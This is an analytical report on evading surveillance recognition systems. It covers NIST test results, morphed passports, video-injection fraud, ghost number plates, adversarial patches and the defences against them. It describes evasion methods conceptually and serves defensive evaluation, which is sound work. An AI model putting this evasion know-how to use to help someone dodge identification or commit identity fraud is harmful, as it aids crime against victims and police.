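The best programs rarely miss anyone. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) already found error rates below 0.2% when they searched good portraits of 12 million people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that a program from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a search of that size. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, or about one search in 670. These figures come from different rounds and possibly different settings, so they don't show which company is ahead.

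The newest results are mostly rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every mugshot category and that its errors on visa and border pictures had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing and that they now also compete on matching faces seen from the side. Progress on side views would matter to an evader, because turning away from the camera is the simplest way to hide a face. In September, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to the top of the rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). NIST has since begun requiring new participants to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one checks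 before they can enter (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

However, mugshots are very easy to match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The Corsight street system missed 10.7% of people on its watchlist at a threshold of 55, about 70 times NEC's miss rate. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different software and watchlists.

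### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

An accuracy test measures a model's average performance on ordinary photographs. Like the toy face detector described earlier, a model can cope with random changes and still fail when an attacker chooses them. A test of ordinary pictures, even millions of them, would probably never include the combination of changes an attacker would choose. Two models could therefore have the same miss rate of 0.15% even if a pair of printed glasses fooled only one of them.

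Higher accuracy helps against cruder disguises. The newer models that Petrelli and colleagues tried recognised far more people in patterned snoods than the older ones did. But the researchers used the same patterns against every model rather than redesigning them to beat the newer ones.

NIST's test of masked faces has a similar limitation. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the institute used software in 2020 to draw masks onto existing photographs, and published results for 152 algorithms. It first masked only one of the two pictures in each comparison, then both, and measured false matches as well as missed ones. This is a good way to test how much a model depends on the nose and mouth. But the masks were ordinary pandemic masks, and NIST did not look for the shape or pattern that would cause the most errors.

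### The 2023 test of masks and fakes

*Presentation attack detection* is software that checks whether a picture shows a genuine, undisguised face or a mask, photograph or other artefact held up to the camera. It is separate from the face matcher, which tries to work out whose face it is.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. All 82 were designed to detect impersonation, but only 27 were also designed to detect evasion, the attack that matters for a watchlist. The test used about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces.

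NIST used nine types of attack and named three of them: protective face masks, such as surgical masks; flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head; and photographs held up to the camera on paper or a tablet. It described only the types that several developers could detect well, and kept the other six secret so that developers would not tune their software to them.

Each algorithm gave every picture a score from −1, for certainly genuine, to 1, for certainly an attack. For any threshold T, there are then two error rates:

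miss rate = attack pictures scoring below T ÷ all attack pictures

false alarm rate = genuine pictures scoring T or above ÷ all genuine pictures

The miss rate is formally called the *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER), and the false alarm rate is called the *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER). NIST reported the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate, and the false alarm rate at a 1% miss rate. The first measure suits a busy border gate, where false alarms hold up travellers, and the second suits access to a bank account, where a missed attack is expensive.

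The table shows the results for evasion. The third and fourth columns show results with 1% false alarms allowed. The last column shows the lowest false alarm rate any algorithm achieved while catching 99% of the attacks.

| Attack | Pictures | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best | False alarms when catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | 0% | 51% | 0% |
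| Silicone mask | 207 | 5% | 68% | 1.4% |
| Photo or tablet | 1,417 | 0.9% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Photo or tablet, edges out of view | 1,417 | 6% | 83% | 5.2% |
| Secret type 1 | 3,310 | 13% | 55% | 15.1% |
| Secret type 2 | 105 | 12% | 64% | 3.5% |
| Secret type 4 | 619 | 62% | 90% | 19.1% |
| Secret type 5 | 256 | 0% | 82% | under 0.1% |
| Secret type 7 | 4,629 | 14% | 84% | 3.5% |
| Secret type 9 | 6,473 | 5% | 41% | 2.8% |

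Type 4 was the hardest to detect. Even the best algorithm missed 62% of these attacks, and catching 99% of them meant wrongly flagging about one genuine face in five. Photographs held up to the camera were much easier to detect, partly because the software could pick up the edge of the paper or the person's hands. When NIST zoomed in so that only the pictured face was visible, the best algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6%.

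No algorithm was best at detecting every type of attack. One from the South Korean company Kakao Brain had the lowest miss rate for four of the secret types, but it missed 57% of the silicone masks and 82% of the type 4 attacks. Mei Ngan, who led the study, said in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?* that some developers could catch two or three types but "none caught them all".

The share of missed attacks also depended heavily on the threshold. For type 7, an algorithm from the Taiwanese company CyberLink missed 52% of attacks when the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate, but only 1% when it was set for 3.5%. A buyer who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the software.

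### Why evasion was harder to detect

Several algorithms did worse at detecting evasion than impersonation, even on the same pictures. With false alarms limited to 1%, CyberLink's software missed 13% of the type 4 attacks when used to detect impersonation and 63% when used to detect evasion. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers may have designed the two functions to catch different kinds of attack. Developers may also have put more work into impersonation, since banks and phone companies mainly need to stop people from logging in as somebody else.

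Video helped some algorithms detect attacks. NIST had 747 videos with a matching still from the same session. One algorithm from Kasikorn Labs, in Thailand, missed 10% of impersonation attacks in the stills but 4% in the videos, while the Kakao Brain algorithm missed 1% in the stills and 4% in the videos. Adding together the scores of four good algorithms improved detection more dependably, and the combination beat the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation and most types of evasion.

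The trade press was more positive about the study. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most attempts. That conclusion is reasonable for a business worried about photographs of its customers, but it doesn't hold for type 4 evasion. The article quotes the technology chief of Aware, an American developer, who said the company performed "exceptionally well" in both tasks. One of Aware's algorithms had the best result for type 4 when it had to catch 99% of attacks. But with false alarms limited to 1%, even the better of its two algorithms missed more than half of the evasion attacks for five of the nine types.

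### From a border gate to a street

The test's limits don't all bias the results in the same direction. Developers chose whether to enter, so the results may not be typical of software on sale. NIST tested only software that examines ordinary colour pictures. A phone that also measures depth, or asks its owner to blink, might catch attacks that these algorithms missed. But the methods behind all nine types were already public, so developers could have prepared for them. A new kind of disguise might do better than the table suggests.

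The pictures were also much easier to analyse than those from a street camera. Each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, near the centre of the frame, and the camera did not move. NIST designed the study mainly for unattended identity checks, such as opening an account from home.

A false alarm rate of 1% would be too high for most streets. In the imaginary crowd of 20,000 people used earlier, it would produce about 200 false alarms, compared with 3.5 from the Corsight face matcher at a threshold of 55. Catching 99% of type 4 attacks would produce about 3,800 false alarms in the same crowd.

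Even a correct alarm would be less useful on a street than at a gate, where staff can keep the barrier closed until the traveller removes the mask. On the street, officers would learn only that somebody had covered their face. Most people in surgical masks have done nothing wrong, and officers would still have to identify the person.

NIST also counted a picture as a detected attack if the software failed to process it. That makes sense at a gate, which can refuse entry when processing fails. A street system usually moves on to the next face, so the same failure would let an evader go unidentified.

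The algorithms date from early 2023, and current ones are probably better. The US Department of Homeland Security has run a newer test, RIVR-2, which covers presentation attacks, deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), identity documents and selfies. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the department plans to name the companies in the next round. That will help buyers compare products for online identity checks, but selfies are much easier to check than faces in a crowd.

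### What a certificate shows

NIST took its error measures from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The standard describes how to run a test and report the errors but doesn't set a maximum error rate, so any pass mark comes from the laboratory or certification scheme.

A certificate of conformity can therefore show that a laboratory tested a particular version of a product by a recognised method, and that the product met the scheme's limit for the attacks the laboratory tried. This is useful because a product that accepts a printed photograph is unlikely to pass. But the result depends heavily on which attacks the laboratory chose. Kakao Brain's other algorithm missed less than 1% of the protective masks and less than 1% of the photographs in NIST's evasion test, but 68% of the silicone masks and 89% of the type 4 attacks. A laboratory that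 tried only protective masks and photographs would have given it an excellent result.

The number of attempts matters too. If a laboratory tries a mask 100 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone at an unattended terminal would have about an even chance of getting in within 23 attempts. A limit on attempts would prevent this, but it is a setting of the whole system, not of the detection software.

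A certificate for presentation attack detection doesn't cover the face matcher, so it is irrelevant to a street system that has no such detection or whose operator has turned the detection off.

### Tests for the British police

British police have commissioned tests that are closer to how they use face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory worked with the forces in London and South Wales to test live cameras, searches after an incident, and checks that begin when an officer photographs someone. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces already knew from NIST's results that their software was accurate, and wanted to know how it performed in their own operations.

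Later tests examined whether the software is equally accurate for different groups. Cognitec's software, which British police use for retrospective searches, found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the collection, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But in some circumstances, DIGIT reports, the software returned false matches for 5.5% of Black people and 4.0% of Asian people, compared with 0.04% of white people.

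In response to those findings, the government has bought a replacement that it can use at settings with no significant difference between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test. The laboratory has also tested an Idemia algorithm for a planned national face matching service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that work. But the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

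Resistance to attack has received less attention. The 2026 Corsight test aimed to assess "performance, accuracy and equitability", according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The National Physical Laboratory already had almost everything it needed to test evasion, including volunteers, police cameras and a watchlist. It could have asked some volunteers to walk past the cameras again while trying to avoid recognition.

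### Attacks designed for one model

None of these tests measures how well a face recognition product resists an attack computed to defeat it. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues organised a research competition on this problem. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025), they say that NIST's programme includes presentation attacks but does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning.

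Six of NIST's attack types are secret, so one of them could have been a printed pattern. But NIST ran every algorithm on the same stored pictures, so the results can't show how much more an attacker would achieve by designing a pattern for one model.

The ISO standard's definition of a presentation attack seems broad enough to include printed glasses, so the definition alone doesn't explain the lack of such tests. NIST also has the developers' software on its own computers and could run query attacks against it.

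TrojAI, the US government programme on backdoors, tested deliberate attacks, but not on surveillance products. Academic researchers have built their own tests. Tremoço and colleagues mention FACESEC, which includes both digital and physical attacks and accounts for how much the attacker knows. Their own competition used only edited photographs, so the altered pictures never had to pass through a camera.

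All the product tests described here are of face recognition, so they provide no direct evidence about number plate readers, person detectors, weapon detectors or *gait recognition*, which identifies people by how they walk. Each of these needs a separate test. Dirt and glare can make a number plate hard to read, and a driver may alter it. A gait system might recognise someone in a mask but fail if she changes her walk. For a weapon detector, testers would need to check whether someone could disguise the outline of a gun, and how often the software mistakes a phone or an umbrella for a gun.

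## What have criminals actually done?

Criminals have got past recognition systems with copied number plates, blended passport photographs and prepared video. None of these methods requires an adversarial patch, and most require no knowledge of the recognition model.

Criminals have long covered their faces, but this rarely comes to court as an attack on software. A robber in a balaclava is hiding from the shop assistant as much as from the camera, and his trial is about whether he committed the robbery, not whether a face matcher would have recognised him. A realistic silicone mask is harder for the police to deal with, because bystanders may take it for a real face, but the trial would still be about the robbery. NIST's test, in which the best algorithm missed 5% of the silicone masks used for evasion, is therefore a better guide than criminal cases to how well software detects masks.

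### Copied and unreadable number plates

There is far more evidence of drivers evading plate readers. Some use "ghost plates", which look normal to people but are unreadable to cameras. Others copy another vehicle's plate. The reader records this copied, or *cloned*, plate correctly but the police get a record of the wrong car, so a more accurate model wouldn't help.

Organised criminals often use illegal number plates, for instance when moving illegal goods by road, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* (September 2026). The British government is funding a new national policing centre to tackle the problem, and officers are testing goggles that reveal plates altered to defeat cameras. Drivers can be fined up to £1,000 for displaying a plate incorrectly.

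Many users have pettier motives. A parliamentary inquiry heard evidence that taxi drivers were tampering with plates "en masse" to avoid drop-off and road charges, according to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. Supply is also poorly controlled. Britain has 34,455 registered plate suppliers, many working from private homes or small workshops, and the authorities don't run background checks on them. Some had serious convictions, including for fraud, though that doesn't prove they sold illegal plates.

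Cloning usually comes to light when the owner of the copied plate starts receiving someone else's speeding and parking penalties and complains. Reports of suspected cloning rose 53%, from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to BVRLA's *Crackdown on illegal number plates*. Some of that rise could reflect more cameras or more willingness to complain.

Ghost plates don't result in anyone being billed, so complaints can't show how common they are. *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'* (Lancefield, 2025) reports researchers' estimate that up to one in 15 British vehicles may have plates designed to evade cameras. The true share could be lower, because a plate can break the rules without being meant to fool a camera.

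A count in Birmingham is more informative in one respect, because it didn't depend on a driver being caught or an owner complaining. New technology identified more than 4,000 non-compliant plates at a single location in two weeks, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one in 15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025). Calculating a rate would require the number of vehicles that passed. For example, 4,000 would be one in 15 if 60,000 vehicles passed, but one in 150 if 600,000 did.

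### One passport, two faces

A *morph* is a photograph that blends two people's faces. A man could apply for a passport with a morph of himself and a paying traveller. If the passport office accepts the picture, it issues a genuine passport that both men can use.

Morphing changes the stored picture, whereas ordinary impersonation changes the face in front of the camera to match it. A morph can match both of the two men even if they don't match each other. In the simplest case, its embedding lies halfway between theirs. If their embeddings are at right angles, the men score 0 against each other, but the morph scores cos 45°, or about 0.71, against both. At a threshold of 0.5, either man gets through the gate. If they look somewhat alike and score 0.3 against each other, the morph scores about 0.81 against both. Real morphs won't land exactly halfway, so their scores will differ from these.

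Human officials can make the same mistake. NIST's guidance for passport offices and border agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), explains that people find it much harder to spot a morph when they know neither face in it. It adds that anyone can make a morph with a phone app and little skill.

Some of the best-documented cases come from Slovenia. They seem to have begun in 2020, when officials caught several passengers from one flight, according to a Slovenian interior ministry official's conference talk covered in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). The passengers had already passed through automated gates, and an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. They wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000.

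This was an organised business. According to *Morphing Attack Potential* (Busch, 2022), sellers offered Albanian citizens a Slovenian passport and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. In the 12 months to September 2021, police at Ljubljana airport detected more than 40 cases. The trade may have been growing, or officers may have found more morphs because they knew to look for them.

Border inspectors across Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphed photographs, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, but nobody knows how many they missed. Ngan and Grother also say the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and note that traditional border and immigration work uncovered the cases they cite.

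A morphed passport defeats a one-to-one check, but it doesn't hide the traveller from a one-to-many search, because his face is unchanged. If police have his custody photograph on a watchlist, a street camera can match him to it whatever name is in his passport.

### How well software detects morphs

NIST has tested morph detection software since 2018. A *single-image* detector checks only the suspicious photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or distorted irises. A *differential* detector compares that photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture that a border gate has just taken.

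NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, accuracy could fall to well below 40%. Fraudsters can choose from many programs, so a passport office would be unwise to rely on the higher figure. The best differential detectors were more consistent, with accuracy from 72% to 90%.

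As with street cameras, most alarms will be false if the targets are rare. If ten out of 10,000 travellers had morphed passport photos, a detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos would catch about seven of the ten and flag about 100 honest travellers. NIST's Mei Ngan used a detector with roughly that performance as an example in May 2026, and suggested running such software in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. That would avoid delaying the queue, but a fraudster might already have crossed the border.

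Better face matchers haven't solved the problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures the share of morphs that match both contributors, with each matcher's threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Ngan showed that over seven years, products from five leading developers, including Cognitec and Idemia, had become much less likely to miss a genuine match but little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs. A likely explanation is that a good matcher has to tolerate changes in age, lighting and expression, and some of that tolerance also helps morphs match.

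The scores can still provide a clue. If someone renews a passport with a morph, a search of old passport photographs should return pictures of that person with high scores, but lower than a genuine photograph would produce. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury and poor picture quality can also lower a score, so an investigator needs other evidence. Fingerprints may help, because officials often collect them in person.

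According to Ngan and Grother, the most effective protection is to keep morphs out of the system, for example by having staff take the passport photograph. The applicant then has no chance to edit the photograph, so software doesn't need to look for traces of an edit.

### Video in place of a face

Many apps check a person's face using the camera on that person's phone. A criminal who controls the phone can send the app a prepared video instead of the live camera feed. This is called *video injection*. Unlike a presentation attack, it doesn't require holding anything up to the camera.

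The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a large fraud in Shanghai. A group used photographs and personal details bought on the black market to get past the face check on a Chinese government tax platform, and could then issue false tax invoices through a shell company. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. Face checks may require such movements as proof that a person is present, and one suspect said that "the system accepted that I was in front of the camera".

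Prosecutors said two people had been running the scheme since 2018 and the invoices were worth 500 million yuan, then about $76 million. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan in what appears to be the same case. Neither article explains what first alerted investigators, but false invoices leave records that tax officials can check long after the face check.

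MITRE, an American non-profit that collects reports of attacks on AI, describes what looks like this case as an "adversarial attack" on a face recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. That wording could mislead, because the group animated photographs of real people and bypassed the camera, and the published account doesn't mention a computed pattern. The 500 million yuan was also the value of the invoices, not necessarily the amount the state lost or the criminals earned.

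Smaller frauds have used similar methods. A court in Changsha, in southern China, sentenced a student to one year and ten months in prison for using AI-generated face videos to reset victims' payment passwords, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*. Police in Hangzhou arrested four people suspected of turning still photos into videos to break into accounts and sell the personal data. They had reportedly earned 200,000 yuan, according to the AI Incident Database.

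These cases are strong evidence that criminals can defeat a face check on a phone, but weak evidence about street cameras. The fraudsters owned the phones and could prepare the video in private. To do the same, someone walking past a police van would first have to break into the police's equipment.

### The cartel and Mexico City's cameras

Criminals can also use a camera network against the people investigating them. On 26 June 2025, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog announced a report on how well the FBI protects its staff and operations from widespread surveillance (DOJ OIG, 2025). The report describes a hacker who worked for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

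CyberScoop's *Hacker helped kill FBI sources, witnesses in El Chapo case* quotes a report on a hacker who watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call records and location data, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel then intimidated some potential informants and witnesses and killed others.

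The FBI learned of the hacker in 2018 from someone connected to the cartel, so the public account rests partly on what that person told an agent. The account also doesn't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras. CyberScoop describes the hacker as having "infiltrated" them, but the verb in the passage it quotes is "used", which would also fit someone with a stolen password or a contact inside the city government. Reuters changed "hacked phones" to "used phone data" in the headline of its article *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025).

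In this account, the cartel was searching for people rather than hiding, so it wanted the cameras to work and didn't need a recognition model to make a mistake. A corrupt insider can search for people this way without any hacking. The Ohio police officer who tracked a former partner with plate-reader data abused a system that was working as intended. An insider could also help an offender hide without causing the model to make an error, for instance by deleting a plate from a watchlist.

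### Why bother with gradients?

According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), attackers generally choose simple tactics, even against AI systems. Researchers have published many powerful attacks that rely on calculations like those behind the printed glasses. But Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security staff have given little priority to defences against such attacks because the attackers they face use simpler methods.

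*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. Their evidence comes from three case studies and a review of papers from leading security conferences. The material they published with their paper includes 100 phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords, and data from a contest on evading phishing detectors. Their conclusion may not hold for cameras.

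*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, points out that real attackers can't see inside the deployed model and that outsiders aren't meant to query it. Both are also true of a police face matcher, and a wanted person can't keep retrying the way someone running a phishing site can. A cloned number plate avoids these difficulties because it works without any knowledge of the plate reader.

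However, an offender doesn't need to compute a pattern if somebody else sells it. The backers of noRecognition's clothing paid for patterns that Swearingen's software had calculated, which few of them could have calculated themselves. Morphing and face animation also involve complicated software, yet criminals adopted both once they could get them in an app. If a computed pattern became equally easy to buy and reliably defeated police cameras, offenders might well use it. At present, doubts about reliability are probably a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

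MITRE's collection of case studies includes a physical attack that fooled a commercial face identification service. MITRE's own staff carried out the attack as an exercise, according to *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* on PromptRiskDB, which republishes the collection.

### Successes that nobody notices

The known cases may give a misleading picture, because missed matches leave no trace for police to investigate. Failed attacks may not be recorded as attacks either, since police who arrest a wanted man in a patterned jumper may not realise that the pattern was meant to fool the recognition system.

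People outside the recognition system, such as the Polish border guard and the owners of cloned plates, exposed several of the known frauds. Someone who evades a street camera may never meet anyone with a reason to complain.

A simple calculation shows how much a lack of cases could prove. Suppose that one in 100 people who use a computed pattern to commit a crime ends up in a public case, and that each person's chance is independent. If 20 people had used one, the probability of no public case would be:

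0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%

If each person who used a pattern had a 1% chance of being publicly exposed, the probability of no public case after 300 people had used one would be only about 5%. Finding no cases would therefore be good evidence against thousands of users, but almost no evidence against 20. Nobody knows the true exposure rate. If it were one in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 users for the probability of no public case to fall to 5%.

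The same problem affects simple methods, so it can't fully explain why most known cases involve them. A ghost plate that works doesn't trigger an alert either, yet the authorities know ghost plates are common. This somewhat supports Apruzzese and colleagues, since computed patterns would be harder to overlook if offenders used them as often.

But ghost plates are also much easier to identify than clothing designed to fool a recognition model. The law sets out what a number plate should look like, so an officer can stop a car and check. There is no such standard for clothing, and an officer who seized a jumper with a computed pattern on it would probably record it as clothing.

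## Can operators defend their systems, and who has the lasting advantage?

Operators can defend against disguises and patterned clothing by changing the recognition model, cleaning up the picture before the model receives it, or checking the model's output against other frames, other sensors or a person's judgement. Each defence reduces accuracy, takes computing time, causes false alarms or requires staff.

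### Training a model on attacks

In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model while it is learning. At each step, software alters a training picture in the way that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the developers are trying to solve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is the right answer, δ is the attack, θ is the model's settings, f is the model's output, L is the size of its error and E is the average over all the pictures. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the δ that makes the error largest, and the outer part represents the developer, who chooses the θ that makes the average error under those attacks smallest. Developers therefore train the model against the worst attack the software can find.

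Adversarial training prepares a detector only for the kinds of attack its developers include, though. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a person detector resist patterned clothing as well as small patches. Training on patches alone barely helped against clothing, and doubling the size of the patches made the detector worse. They got much better results by combining small patches, placed where the detector was most sensitive, with faint changes to the whole image.

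The tests measured *average precision*, a score from 0% to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more of the people present and lower when it reports people who aren't there. Against one clothing pattern, an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector scored 0.2% and the specially trained one scored 60.2%. Against a patch, the score rose from 37.3% to 77.6%. These were computer tests, but the trained detector also found people in most frames of four videos of real patterned clothing. The method worked less well on DN-DETR, a detector with a different design, which scored 16.8% against the same clothing pattern.

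On one set of ordinary pictures, the training lowered Faster R-CNN's score by less than a point, from 96.2% to 95.4%. The loss is often much larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Among models with exactly the same design, the adversarially trained ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on normal pictures, depending on the test. These models sort pictures into categories and do not search for people, so the figures are only a rough guide to surveillance.

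Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of special training if few people attack the system. Suppose 1,000 people on a watchlist walk past a camera, and ten of them wear a pattern that always defeats the ordinary model. That model also misses 10.7% of the other 990, for a total of about 116 people. A specially trained model misses four of the ten but 14.7% of the others, for a total of about 150. The specially trained model would catch more people only if more than about 6% of those on the list wore such patterns.

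### Finding and removing patches

Another approach leaves the recognition model unchanged and tries to remove the patch from the picture first. Some programs use a second model to find patches and cover them. Others smooth areas where the brightness changes abruptly, or use a model of what ordinary pictures look like to find the parts that don't fit. *DisPatch* (2025) replaces the patch with ordinary-looking content from an image generator.

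These defences used to be hard to compare because their designers tested them on different attacks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran 11 of them through the same tests. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then digitally added the patches to photographs to produce 94,000 test pictures. The table shows the nine defences that offer no mathematical guarantee. Without any defence, the detectors' average precision at finding people was 30.7%.

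| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Model of ordinary pictures | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Outlines suspicious areas | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in brightness | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Detector trained on patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Outlines suspicious areas | 60.9% | 20.6% |
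| Jedi | Unusually complex areas | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the model | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Image generator | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet did clearly better in its worst case, which matters more against someone who can choose the attack. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, so one second of video at 25 frames a second would take more than 12 minutes to process.

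NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet did more to restore detections. A defence can find a patch and still do harm by covering too much of the rest of the image. When the researchers tested the defences on printed patches, PAD removed the patches but often treated the person as part of the patch. As a result, many defences that had scored lower than PAD in digital tests performed better on the printed patches.

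For that physical test, the team photographed 30 kinds of patch with an iPhone, in five levels of light and at angles from straight ahead to fully side-on. The attacks weakened with distance, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% at 0 metres to 85% at 9 metres. The researchers list their distances as 3, 6 and 9 metres, so the 60% presumably covers the closest pictures. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with scores 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

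The test produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. That is too few to try every patch at every combination of distance, light and angle, so the general trends are more reliable than any result for a single patch.

Patches that looked like natural images were harder to remove, but they were weaker to begin with. With no defence, the detectors scored 73.5% against one natural-looking design and 33.9% against the more conspicuous kind that Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019. NutNet raised these scores to 80.5% and 72.3%, so the conspicuous patch was still the more effective of the two.

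Training on a wider range of examples can improve a defence considerably. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their collection, its score against a kind of patch not in the collection rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Ad-YOLO improved much less against the same patch, from 18.3% to 22.4%.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Most of those results come from patches designed to fool a detector, not the defence protecting it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If a defence searches for abrupt changes in brightness, for example, the attacker can look for a smoother pattern that still fools the detector.

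NAPGuard came close to first place in the comparison, but when Li and colleagues designed two clothing patterns with full knowledge of it, the protected detector scored 2.2% against one and 0.4% against the other. All the other patch-removal programs they tried also failed against the clothing. They did not test PAD, which held up well against the adaptive patches in Zheng and colleagues' study, probably because it relies on a large, complicated model that makes an attack difficult to calculate.

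Some defences fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the toy face detector described earlier rounded its total to the nearest whole number before deciding. Changing one pixel would move the total by only 0.0001, so the rounded number would stay the same and the attacker couldn't tell from it whether the change helped. But the right 10,000 changes would still lower the total from 0.8 to −0.2, and the rounded number from 1 to 0. The attacker can find those changes by doing the calculation without the rounding.

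Seven of nine defences at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on hidden gradients, and researchers got around all seven, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Developers then began testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all 13 newer defences they examined, although nearly all had been through such a test. The designers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an older one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

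AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this was not possible because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for dozens of published defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time on real research code, and another succeeded 75% of the time on simplified versions written for teaching. Far more capable models have since come out, so current agents could probably break many more defences.

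This record is discouraging for defenders, but it mostly concerns attackers who have the model and the defence on their own computer. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly explored adaptive attacks by outsiders. A wanted person on a shopping street doesn't know which defence the police use, or whether they use one, so a defence that fails against an attacker with full access might still stop her.

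### Guarantees against small patches

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no patch of a given size can change the model's answer for a particular picture. This holds for adaptive attacks too, as long as the attacker stays within the proof's assumptions.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) does this for object detectors. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the picture and, for each line, runs the detector twice, covering a different side each time. If there is one patch, some of the covered versions will hide it completely, and the detector may then find the person from the parts still in view. The software combines the results and removes duplicates. A separate procedure checks whether a given person would be found wherever the patch was and whatever it looked like.

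The detector has to run once for each covered version, so 20 versions take roughly 20 times as much computing as one. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a trade-off among the strength of the guarantee, accuracy on ordinary pictures and speed. A related approach guarantees only a warning when a patch has changed the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such warnings to pictures that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the model gets wrong.

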